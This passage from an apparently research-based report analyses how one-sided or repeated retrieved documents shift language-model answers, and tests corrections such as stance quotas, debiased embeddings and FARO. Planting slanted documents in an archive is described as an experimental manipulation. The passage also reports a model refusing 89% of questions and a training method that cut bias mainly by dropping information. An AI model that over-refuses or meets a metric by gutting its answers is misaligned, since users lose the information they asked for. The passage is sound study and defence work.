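where v(a_q) is the label for the answer to question q, and Q′ is the set of questions with a usable answer. Refusals and blocked answers don't count. If 50 of 100 answers are for, 20 are against and 30 are neutral, the score is +0.30.

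The researchers calculated the share of added documents for each topic as n / (N + n), where n is the number added and N is the number of ProCon passages already there, about 35 on average. They then averaged the shares across topics.

| Average share of added documents | Score when all are for | Score when all are against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
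| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Yang and colleagues compare these scores with zero, and all eight 95% confidence intervals exclude it. For pass-through, the better comparison is +0.043, the score with no added documents. Relative to that baseline, the largest share of documents moved the answers by 0.33 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. The smallest share on the "for" side may have had no effect, since its interval, +0.014 to +0.215, includes +0.043. The baseline is a little uncertain because the researchers reused older answers for it and had no record of the exact model version. The gap between the two columns doesn't depend on the baseline, and it grows from 0.24 at the smallest share to 0.70 at the largest.

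They repeated the test at 18.9% with four other models.

| Model | All for | All against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

Gemma's answers moved about half as far as the other models' answers. Gemma also gave the most unusable answers, 18 of 210 with added documents in favor and 9 with added documents against. Even if all of these had followed the added documents, its gap would have been only about 0.51, so Gemma seems less affected than the others.

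The prompt probably made all the models follow their documents more closely than an ordinary chatbot would. It required them to answer only from the retrieved text and did not let them refuse or say the documents were insufficient. A chatbot without those rules could use what it learned in training or warn the user that its sources all took the same side.

### Why a small share had a large effect

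The 18.9% share refers to the ProCon material in the archive, but the model read only five documents. On average, 1.74 of those five (35%) were added documents when the additions were in favor, and 1.42 (28%) when they were against. Many of the other documents also took a side, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the five favored each side before balancing. Their results show how answers respond to a change in the archive, but not how they respond when, for example, the five documents split four to one.

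The added documents also contained little new information, because they restated arguments from ProCon passages already in the archive. A careful reader who noticed the repetition would have had almost no reason to change sides, but models don't seem to discount repetition reliably. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models the results of repeated tosses, either written out one by one or summarized as a count. Sixteen further results moved the estimates of two Qwen models about twice as far when stated as a count, although the information was the same. The paper concludes that models weigh evidence by the units it is presented in. A model may therefore count seven documents that repeat one argument as seven pieces of evidence.

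*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports a similar effect in a smaller test, which used questions with two correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B received one document supporting the first answer and one to three supporting the second. All the documents were accurate and relevant. As the imbalance grew, the model more often left out the answer with less support, and performance fell by up to 8%.

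### Balancing the sources

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the shift by changing which five documents the model reads. A small classifier labels the 20 top-ranked documents as for, against or neutral. The system takes the two highest-ranked documents for, the two highest-ranked against and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a group has too few documents, the system searches down to the 50th-ranked document. If there still aren't enough, it fills the remaining places with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever their stance.

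Finally, the system adds a warning to the prompt that the documents may over-represent one position, with an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. The researchers tested the quota and this added text separately at the two largest shares.

| Added documents | No correction | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
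| For, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The quota alone brought the scores 59% to 88% closer to zero. The instruction alone brought them 31% to 44% closer when the added documents were in favor, but only 8% to 10% closer when they were against. The instruction would be expected to do less, since a model can't weigh arguments it hasn't been given. With both corrections, the other four models' scores fell between −0.034 and +0.063. At the smallest share of added documents, Claude's improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.18 after correction for multiple tests).

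Balancing also changed the answers when the researchers had added no documents. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 with both corrections and 4.0 without them. Two human raters compared a sample of about 50 pairs and also preferred the coverage of the balanced answers, though by a smaller margin than GPT-5.4 did on the same pairs. Accuracy and support from sources hardly changed. The better coverage helps a reader who wants to know what each side argues, but the rating doesn't measure whether an answer gives a weak argument too much space.

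### When the labels are wrong

The quota depends on the classifier, which labeled 90.5% of the added documents correctly. Because the model reads five documents per question, the share of questions affected by errors is larger than the share of documents mislabeled. At least one of the five was mislabeled on 30% of questions when the added documents argued for, and on 23% when they argued against. Most errors confused "for" with "against", which harms a quota more than any other labeling error.

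One question was whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two added documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting with words such as "disaster" and "nonstarter". The classifier labeled both as against, apparently because of their tone, so they filled the two places reserved for opposing documents. The model received four documents for voting machines, none against and one neutral. Balancing had increased the number of added documents from three to four.

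Across all the questions, errors like this did not clearly ruin the correction. The remaining slant was clearly larger for questions with a wrong label than for those without one in only one of six conditions. But the classifier's task was easy, because it had trained on ProCon passages about other topics and those passages openly argue for a conclusion.

News reports often don't state a stance. A stance classifier would probably label the one-sided but plainly worded report on the Ukrainian town as neutral, and the report might then fill the place the quota reserves for a neutral document. A stance quota can balance opinion pieces, but it would miss much of the informational bias in news.

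### Varied documents can all take one side

Search systems already have methods for avoiding repetitive results, and it would be convenient if these also balanced stance. Yang and colleagues tested a common one, maximal marginal relevance, which builds a list one document at a time. At each step it picks the document d with the highest value of

λ Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) max Sim(d, d_j),

where Sim measures similarity, q is the question and the maximum is over the documents d_j already on the list. With λ = 0.5, as here, relevance to the question and difference from the earlier documents count equally.

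At the 18.9% share, when the added documents were on the "against" side, this method let through fewer of them than the quota alone did (0.90 of five, compared with 0.99), but its answers were more slanted (−0.148, compared with +0.038). When the added documents were on the "for" side, this method scored +0.197 and the quota alone scored +0.153, which is too close to show a difference. Choosing five of the top 20 documents at random did worse than the quota in both directions.

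Selecting documents for variety removes near-copies, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining documents disagree. Five articles against selling birth control without a prescription could each discuss a different topic: side effects, missed checkups, cost, religion and teenagers. They would share little wording but still give a model only one side.

### Changing the search model

The quota corrects the list after the search. Another approach changes the search itself, which usually relies on an embedding model. This model turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, and the system retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) trained embedding models to favor documents from a chosen side and measured how the answers changed.

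Their political test had 200 questions, each with one liberal and one conservative answer to choose from, and the system retrieved a single document. Scores ran from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). They modeled the result as

R = s·E + L + ε.

Here R is the slant of the answers, E is the slant of the retrieved documents, L is the language model's slant without documents, and s is how sensitive the model is to those documents. The remaining term, ε, covers other effects of adding a document, such as those of its quality or relevance.

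With the ordinary embedding model, the retrieved documents scored −0.43 and Mistral 7B's answers scored −0.52. To bring Mistral's answers to zero, the documents had to score +0.53. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 0.54, so Mistral's answers shifted by about half as much as the documents' slant did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the documents had to score only +0.04 to bring the answers to zero, and the slope calculated the same way is about 1.0.

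The correction is harder to predict than the formula suggests. Llama 405B scored −0.81 without documents, but the line gives a score of about −0.04 when the documents are neutral. The term ε must therefore be about +0.77, which is far too large to treat as noise. An engineer can't choose the right embedding model from L alone and has to test it together with the language model, as Kim and colleagues also say. If the company later replaces the language model, the old correction may be too strong or too weak.

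Some models can't be corrected this way. Qwen 2 7B had a strong liberal tilt on these questions and responded so little to documents that even the most conservative embedding model didn't bring its tilt to zero. Choosing randomly among the top results also failed, because nearly all of them leaned the same way.

The correction also made the search results modestly less relevant. On a standard measure of the top search result, the embedding model chosen for Mistral scored 0.486, compared with 0.526 for the original. The slant labels are a weaker part of the evidence, because the model's labels for documents' political lean matched those of human annotators only 60% of the time, though the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

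### Predicting the slant before choosing documents

Real systems retrieve several documents, and a model may give more weight to the first than to the fourth. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the formula to

R = Σ_p w_p E_p + L + ε,

where E_p is the average slant of the documents in position p and w_p is that position's weight. To estimate the weights for five documents, they made each position all liberal, all conservative or evenly mixed across questions, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They ran the questions under each one and fitted the formula to the results. On political questions, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation in combinations that they had held back from the fitting. Llama and Gemma relied most on the early documents, while Qwen spread its attention more evenly.

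Their method, called FARO, then looks for documents that are relevant but keep the predicted slant small. In its general form, it maximizes

Σ relevance − λR²,

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on removing slant. In the experiments, the researchers chose the most relevant selection whose predicted slant was between −0.1 and +0.1. The table gives the measured scores on 200 political questions, with five documents per question. A relevance of 1 means that FARO kept the five most relevant of the 20 candidates, and 0 means it used the five least relevant.

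| Model | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | FARO | Relevance with FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | −0.135 | −0.13 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 | −0.365 | +0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |

Ordinary retrieval from this archive, which was half liberal and half conservative, removed about half of Qwen's tilt and two-thirds of Llama's. FARO removed most of the rest, except with Gemma, where FARO seems to have predicted an acceptable slant and left the documents unchanged.

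The low scores for Gemma and Mistral without documents are misleading because refusals count as zero here. Gemma refused 89% of the questions, so a score of −0.10 on 200 questions means it answered 22 and chose the liberal option on 21. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Leaving out refusals, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the score then depends on which questions the model answered.

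FARO also balances the whole set of questions rather than each answer. If half the questions get five liberal documents and the other half get five conservative ones, every E_p is zero, and a model with no tilt of its own has a predicted slant of zero, even though every user reads one-sided evidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't establish fairness for individual answers. A quota for each question is cruder but closer to what the person asking needs.

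Both methods can also correct a model's slant by giving it documents slanted the other way. As with the Ukrainian military sources, this correction may only be one slant offsetting another.

### When the evidence favors one side

All these methods treat zero as the right score. Zhao and colleagues say this target follows from how they built their questions and is not a general requirement. But in their example question about the effects of animal agriculture, the conservative answer, that eating meat is a personal choice, is mainly about values, while the liberal answer, that animal agriculture does significant environmental harm, is largely a factual claim. A model that chose the liberal answer because its documents contained good evidence would count as slanted.

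The near-zero baseline in the experiment by Yang and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. ProCon supplied 738 passages for and 740 against, so a model that followed its sources would score close to zero regardless of how good the arguments were. A score of zero can also come from 210 neutral answers or from 105 confident answers on each side.

If most of the evidence supports one side, equal quotas produce false balance. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) models how this can happen in news coverage. Experts in the model are either unanimous and right or evenly divided. A journalist asks one expert at random and also reports an opposing expert if an interest group has recruited one. Recruiting is harder when the experts are unanimous, so on most topics groups recruit only when opinion is divided, and readers can infer the division from a two-sided report. When the stakes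 are high enough, both groups always recruit someone, so every report has two sides and readers learn nothing from it about what experts think.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that experts are divided on a question. If two-sided reports appear only when experts are divided, seeing one raises that probability to 100%. If every report is two-sided, seeing one leaves it at 30%. A quota that gives a model two documents for, two against and one neutral removes information in the same way. The model can no longer tell a pool with 17 documents for, 2 against and 1 neutral from a pool with 9, 10 and 1.

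Shapiro applies his model to climate change. Most American newspaper coverage in the early 2000s gave roughly equal attention to both sides, and in 2010 only 52% of Americans thought that most scientists believed global warming was happening. Northwestern University (2022) reported on research that found such coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, though the 2010 figure doesn't prove that the newspaper coverage caused the doubt.

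Language models don't necessarily create false balance by themselves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that the models did not shift toward false balance when users asked skeptical questions. A quota could introduce a problem these models didn't have, much as Lu and Zhang's balanced articles made forecasts less accurate.

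The objection is strongest when the documents are independent. If 17 reporters each visited the Ukrainian town and 15 found the defenses intact, the 15-to-2 split is useful evidence, and a quota discards it. If the 15 articles all rewrite one army briefing, the split mostly reflects how widely the briefing circulated. A quota suited Yang and colleagues' experiment well because the documents they added were of this second kind.

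### Weighting by the quality of evidence

One reply to the objection is to weight documents by how much they should change a belief. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the weight of the k-th piece of evidence as

w_k = logit(p_k) − logit(p_(k−1)),

where p_k is the model's probability after reading it and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a model starts at 50% and reads two weak documents for a claim, each with a weight of +0.2, and two strong ones against it, each with a weight of −1.5. The total is −2.6, and the probability falls to about 7%. By count, the evidence was tied.

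However, these weights measure what influences the model's answers, which may differ from what should influence them. If a model treats seven versions of one argument as seven findings, its weights will contain the same error. It may help to prompt the model to judge quality, as *ConflictScore* (2026) does with a prompt to consider how recent and credible the sources are instead of siding with the majority. But the instruction that Yang and colleagues tested had little effect unless the documents also changed, so a prompt alone may not be enough.

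Human readers have trouble with this too. Koehler gave his participants a full count of expert opinion, which is close to ideal weight-of-evidence reporting. Those who also read one comment from each side were still less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where about 90% of the experts agreed. In his film studies, the distortion was larger when participants had to rate each comment, which required them to read it closely.

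Weighting is easier to justify for forecasts, because researchers can check the weights against what happened. No outcome will show whether schools should use standardized tests. On questions like that, where much of the disagreement is about values, an equal quota for each side is a reasonable default, as long as the answer also makes clear where the factual evidence favors one side.

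## Summaries built from left, center and right articles

A quota can ensure that a model is given articles from both sides of a dispute, but the model still selects which facts go into its answer. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tested this selection by giving models one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning article about the same news and tracing which facts from each article reached the answer. They conclude that models inherit slant from the articles and also "selectively amplify" the slant of some sides. Their data support the claim about inheriting slant much better than the claim about amplifying it.

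### From articles to labeled facts

The PoliFrameQA benchmark starts from 3,066 sets of three American news articles. AllSides supplied both the sets and the outlets' political ratings. GPT-4o-mini wrote one question per set and then checked whether each article alone contained an answer. Only 1,907 questions passed, so if a model's answer ignores one of the articles, it isn't because that article lacked an answer.

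GPT-4o-mini then answered every question three times, using a different article each time. Gemma 3 27B split these reference answers into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim. The articles are excerpts averaging 87 words, so the benchmark tests how models select from about 260 words of news, far less than a forecasting system usually reads.

Lai and colleagues label the facts in two stages. First, a model labels a fact as shared if the reference answer from another side makes the same claim in any wording. Then an automatic detector examines the facts that only one side reports. Following BASIL's definition of informational bias, it labels a fact as biased if including or emphasizing it could sway readers, compared with how the other two sides cover the question.

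| Label | Facts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | about 47,000 | 66% |
| One-sided, neutral | about 19,200 | 27% |
| One-sided, biased | about 5,200 | 7% |

People agree well on the first stage. Two annotators gave the same answer on 83.5% of the decisions they both made, and the automatic matcher's output matched their joint answers 83.7% of the time. The second stage is harder. Five annotators judged each of 594 one-sided facts, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This kappa is calculated as if guesses would split evenly between the labels, but about three-quarters of the votes were "not biased", so annotators would often agree by chance. A version that accounts for this gives 0.29.

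The detector had a kappa of 0.45 with the annotators' majority vote on facts it had not seen, compared with 0.35 for a single annotator against the rest of the panel. It is therefore about as good as a person at a task on which people often disagree. Its labels also depend on the cutoff, since lowering the required probability of bias from 0.30 to 0.25 would add 1,731 facts to the biased group, an increase of about a third.

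The detector's instructions also limit what it can find. They describe specific details, such as numbers, dates and places, as usually neutral. In the prompt's examples, a statement that the former Illinois governor Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy has a bias score of 1, and Benjamin Netanyahu's age has a score of 0. The detector will therefore mostly pick out claims that contain a judgment. It would probably miss the slant in the plainly worded report on the Ukrainian town.

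### Three scores for an answer

The model under test reads all three articles and writes one answer, which Lai and colleagues also split into facts. Call that set of facts A. Let U be the shared and neutral facts from all three sides, without duplicates, and let B_k be the biased facts from side k (left, center or right). The three scores are

Coverage = |U ∩ A| / |U|

BiasRatio = |(B_L ∪ B_C ∪ B_R) ∩ A| / |A|

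SBias_k = |B_k ∩ A| / |B_k|,

where the bars count facts and ∩ picks out the facts from the articles that the answer also states. Coverage is the share of ordinary facts that the answer keeps. BiasRatio is the share of the answer that consists of biased facts, and SBias is the share of one side's biased facts that the answer keeps.

Suppose the question is about a Senate vote on military aid to Ukraine. The three articles contain 14 different shared or neutral facts and four biased ones: two from the left, one from the center and one from the right. The model's answer has ten facts. Seven are shared or neutral, one is a biased fact from the left, one is the biased fact from the right, and one matches none of these facts. Coverage is 7/14, or 50%, and BiasRatio is 2/10, or 20%. SBias is 50% for the left, 0% for the center and 100% for the right.

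A shorter answer doesn't necessarily have a lower BiasRatio. If the model cut five of the seven ordinary facts, BiasRatio would rise to 40%, Coverage would fall to 14%, and SBias wouldn't change. If it instead cut half of all its facts at random, BiasRatio would stay near 20% on average, and both Coverage and SBias would fall by half.

SBias varies widely on single questions because each side averages only 0.9 biased facts per question. Coverage combines the neutral facts from all three sides, so an answer that kept the neutral facts found only in left articles and dropped those found only in right articles could score the same as an even mix. These one-sided neutral facts are almost four times as common as biased ones, and a lopsided choice among them would slant an answer without affecting any of the three scores.

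### How many biased facts the answers kept

Lai and colleagues tested five models on all 1,907 questions. GPT-4o-mini kept 62% to 68% of each side's biased facts, but they excluded it from comparisons because it wrote the reference answers. The table shows the other four models, which are all small and old.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, center | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
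| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |

These models kept about half or more of the biased facts from every side. Adding a web passage on the same topic to the three articles lowered the BiasRatio of Llama 2 and Qwen2 by about a point each, presumably because it diluted the biased content.

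Newer models did no better than the older ones. On a subset of 500 questions, six models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families had BiasRatios between 9.0% and 12.0%, compared with 7.9% for Llama 2 and 10.0% for Qwen2. Larger models kept more biased facts from every side. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen 2.5 family raised SBias by 7.9 points for the left, 12.5 for the center and 5.8 for the right, and going from 8 to 70 billion in Llama 3.1 raised it by 5.1, 3.1 and 8.2 points, respectively.

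Each SBias score on this subset has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so several of these increases could be noise, though the fact that all six scores rose is some evidence of a real effect. The larger models also wrote longer answers (34% longer for Qwen and 17% for Llama), which gave them more room for biased facts but barely changed their Coverage. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters, and the test includes no current leading model.

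### Whether the models amplified the slant

A model inherits slant if biased facts are about as common in its answers as in its sources, and amplifies slant if they are more common. Lai and colleagues don't compare the two directly, but their counts are enough for a rough comparison.

Biased facts are 7.3% of all the labeled facts. Every unmodified model that read only the three articles had a higher BiasRatio than that, which looks like amplification. But a shared fact appears two or three times in the full list, once for each side that reports it, and a normal answer states it once. Lai and colleagues found that removing duplicates shrinks the pool of shared and neutral facts by about 40%, from 66,200 to roughly 39,700. The share of biased facts then becomes

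5,200 / (39,700 + 5,200) ≈ 11.6%.

These models' BiasRatios ranged from 7.6% to 12.0%, so biased facts were often less common in the answers than in the articles, and at most about as common.

Comparing how often models keep biased and ordinary facts gives a less reassuring picture of the newer models. A model that amplifies slant should keep biased facts more often. The four older models kept both kinds at similar rates, 48% to 57% of ordinary facts and 49% to 61% of biased facts. Qwen3 32B kept only 35% of ordinary facts but 51% to 65% of biased ones. Its BiasRatio is still only 10% because many of the facts in its answers match nothing on the labeled list but count in the denominator.

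Some of this gap may come from the way facts are matched. Lai and colleagues suggest that newer models paraphrase more, so the matcher detects fewer of their facts. That would lower Coverage, but it should also lower SBias, unless biased facts are easier to detect when reworded. It is fair to call the bias "inherited" for all the models, but not "amplified" for the older ones. Calling it "amplified" for the newer ones would require a test that compared biased and neutral facts of similar length and generality.

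### The gap between the right and the center

The claim that amplification is selective depends mainly on a comparison between right and center. All four older models kept a larger share of the biased facts in right articles than of those in center articles, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval for every gap includes zero. For Llama 2, which had the largest gap, the interval runs from −1.3 to +7.5. If the models were independent, four gaps in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. They all summarized the same articles, which makes chance agreement more likely.

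The pattern also changes between runs. When Lai and colleagues generated new answers to 100 of the questions, DeepSeek's gap was −10.1 and −6.1 points, compared with +11.0 in the original run. Only TxGemma favored the right every time. On the 500-question subset, four of the six newer models kept more of the center's biased facts than of the right's. Lai and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the gap a tendency rather than a significant effect for any model, but their title still refers to "selective amplification".

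Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because the prompt always listed the articles in the order left, center, right. A model that gave less weight to the middle of its prompt would appear to neglect the center. Evidence on order is mixed. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three articles on abortion (one for, one neutral and one against) in all six possible orders. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first, while the second and third positions did not differ. The same effect would favor the left in PoliFrameQA but would not explain a gap between center and right. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found no significant effect of order in 13 open models.

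Huang and colleagues found that summaries underrepresented centrist content. They gave the models equal numbers of left, center and right articles and used a classifier to estimate the leaning of the summaries. Center content made up 4% to 22% of the output, compared with 33% in an even split, and right-leaning content made up 38% to 66%. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found nearly the opposite when nine models summarized single articles. Gemini 3 Pro, which rated the summaries, tended to label them centrist, even when the prompt had asked for a left-wing or right-wing version.

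The raters may explain much of this disagreement. Gemini 3 Pro also chose "center" too often when Kennedy and colleagues had it label ordinary news articles. Lai and colleagues traced individual facts back to their articles, which avoids having to ask a model which way a whole summary leans.

Summaries can also become more neutral in tone without becoming more balanced in content. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 41,331 summaries of single articles from the AI tools in three web browsers. The summary was less slanted than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and only about 5% of neutral articles received a slanted summary. These ratings cover framing, tone and stance, but not which facts a summary keeps.

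### Four attempts to remove biased facts

Lai and colleagues tried two prompts and two training methods on the 500-question subset. One prompt defined left, center and right reporting and asked for balanced coverage, while the other only asked the model to be neutral. Both training methods used pairs of answers in which the preferred one reproduced fewer biased facts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses people's preferences, but Lai and colleagues used the same pairs to train a second model to score answers, then trained the first model to get high scores.

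| Method | Llama 2: Coverage | Llama 2: BiasRatio | Qwen2: Coverage | Qwen2: BiasRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Prompt with definitions | 43.7% | 7.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Prompt asking for neutrality | 43.7% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| RLHF | 40.4% | 6.4% | not run | not run |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 20.6% | 2.4% |

Every method lowered both Coverage and BiasRatio. The prompts reduced Coverage by only about 1 point for Llama 2 but by 9 to 11 points for Qwen2. RLHF reduced it by about 4 points for Llama 2. DPO reduced BiasRatio by far the most, but it also reduced Coverage by 22 points for Llama 2 and 33 for Qwen2. Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly reduce how much information the answers include instead of filtering out the biased facts. Huang and colleagues found a similar loss with their own debiasing prompts, which reduced the share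 of the articles' people, places and organizations that appeared in the summaries.

The training target probably explains DPO's large loss. It rewarded answers only for containing few biased facts, so the easiest way to improve was to leave facts out. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with factual errors. The researchers gave a model most of its reward only if every claim in its answer was correct. In a test with reference documents, one model's accuracy per claim rose from 85% to 94%, but its answers shrank from 14.2 claims to 5.4, even though the reward included a small penalty for thin answers.

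DPO doesn't have to shorten answers. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize one political side's view, using DPO to favor summaries that scored well on both completeness and faithfulness. Human annotators found that after this training, the average summary included 1.7 of the source's key points, up from 1.3, and 0.62 unsupported points, down from 0.77. An obvious next test would be to reward Coverage as well as low SBias in PoliFrameQA's training.

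DPO lowered BiasRatio, but SBias rose for both models on most or all sides, to between 57% and 69%. Each question has about 2.7 biased facts, so an answer that keeps 60% of them contains about 1.6. If those 1.6 facts make up only 2.6% of the answer, it must contain about 60 facts. Llama 2's ordinary answers have 25 to 30, and the trained model's are supposedly shorter. These averages can't all be right if the scores follow their definitions. Many answers may have become empty or nearly empty and been left out of the SBias average, but Lai and colleagues don't report this. DPO clearly reduced Coverage, but the SBias figures don't show whether it removed biased facts.

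### Answers about COVID-19 treatments

While PoliFrameQA always supplies left, center and right articles, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the retrieved texts share one way of talking about a subject. For *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, they collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the others followed accepted medical standards.

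The researchers grouped the articles by their word combinations using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding features that tend to occur together. An expert then interpreted the groups as discourses. Salari and colleagues used six of these discourses and asked four older models two questions on each of 18 topics, with five answers per question. With retrieval, the model received the three passages from a single discourse that were closest to the question. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the answers were to that discourse's texts, with 1 as the maximum score. The table shows averages across the four models.

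| Discourse of the retrieved texts | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes disputed treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Uses statistics to suggest that these treatments reduce deaths | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Compares treatments and favors questionable drugs | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Discusses the pandemic's psychological effects | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Follows research ethics standards | 0.78 | 0.78 |
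| Encourages sharing and discussing research | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Answers became more similar to the retrieved texts for five of the six discourses. But the largest increase was for articles about mental health, which is a topic rather than a side in the dispute over treatments. Similarity rises whenever an answer shares a text's subject and vocabulary, so an answer that explains why hydroxychloroquine doesn't work could resemble an article that promotes it. The prompt also told the models to use only the retrieved passages, so some increase was certain. Salari and colleagues did not test neutral passages on the same topic as a control, which would have shown how much of the increase came from slant.

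In a second version, the prompt also described the discourse and told the model to reflect it. Salari and colleagues report that this strengthened the effect of retrieval. The average increase in similarity grew from about 0.05 to 0.10, mainly because the answers without retrieval became less similar to the texts. With retrieval, average similarity hardly changed (0.83 compared with 0.84).

The clearest change of position in the study came from Gemini 2.0 Flash with no retrieved passages. Its answer under the ordinary prompt was that trials did not support treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin, but its answer under the prompt that described the discourse was that the combination was potentially effective. Since instructions alone can change an answer this much, measuring the effect of slanted articles alone would require the researchers to keep the instructions neutral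 and score whether each answer recommends the treatment.

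## Whether models discount slanted or unreliable outlets

Quotas and debiasing prompts would matter less if models already gave slanted outlets less weight. Experiments suggest that models adjust for a source's accuracy when the prompt states it, but hardly at all when they have to infer it from the outlet's name.

### What a reader who knew the slant would do

Suppose an outlet publishes a story that shows the attacker gaining ground near the Ukrainian town. Call the story R and a real advance A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an advance given the story is P(A | R) = P(R | A) P(A) / P(R). The same rule holds for no advance, and dividing the first equation by the second removes P(R):

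P(A | R) / P(not A | R) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(R | A) / P(R | not A)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the outlet runs such a story when there has been an advance than when there hasn't.

Suppose a neutral outlet runs the story 80% of the time after an advance and 20% of the time otherwise, a ratio of 4. An outlet slanted toward the attacker runs it 90% and 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. On a quiet day, the slanted outlet can run the story without inventing anything, by describing the artillery the attacker has moved forward and leaving out the rest. A reader who starts with a 10% belief that there was an advance has odds of 1 to 9. The neutral outlet's story raises those odds to 4 to 9, or 31%, and the slanted outlet's story raises them to 1.5 to 9, or 14%. The table adds two other outlets and shows what the reader should believe if no story appears.

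| Outlet | Runs the story after an advance | Runs it without an advance | Belief after the story | Belief if no story appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Slanted toward the attacker | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Slanted toward the defenders | 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |
| Unreliable but not slanted | 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |

A slanted outlet's reports are weaker evidence only when they favor its side. If an outlet that favors the defenders reports an advance, the report deserves as much weight as the neutral outlet's, because the slanted outlet rarely runs such a story without good reason. If it were even more reluctant, and ran the story 20% of the time after an advance and 1% otherwise, the report would be 20 times as likely after an advance, and the reader should raise the probability of an advance from 10% to 69%. A single reliability score discounts reports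 in both directions, which suits an unreliable outlet without a slant but not a slanted one.

A reader who allows for the slant isn't misled on average. The attacker's favorite outlet runs its story 63% of the time. This reader's estimate rises to 14% when the story appears and falls to 2.7% when it doesn't, so the average is still 10%. A reader who mistakes the outlet for a neutral one goes to 31% each time the story appears and averages 20% overall, a directional bias of 10 points.

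Copied stories cause a different error. If five newspapers print the same news agency report, the reader has one piece of evidence and should stay at 31%. Treating the five as independent multiplies the prior odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and gives 99%. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that this is why journalists applying the two-source rule count independent sources rather than publications. But merging all reports of one event would also discard real confirmations.

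Many reports are partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for sources whose errors are normally distributed, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ. In that case, k of them are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth about 1.7, and as a rough guide the reader should go to about 53%.

People make some of these adjustments. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people think less of a scientific result when they learn that private money paid for it.

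### Real outlets and numeric claims

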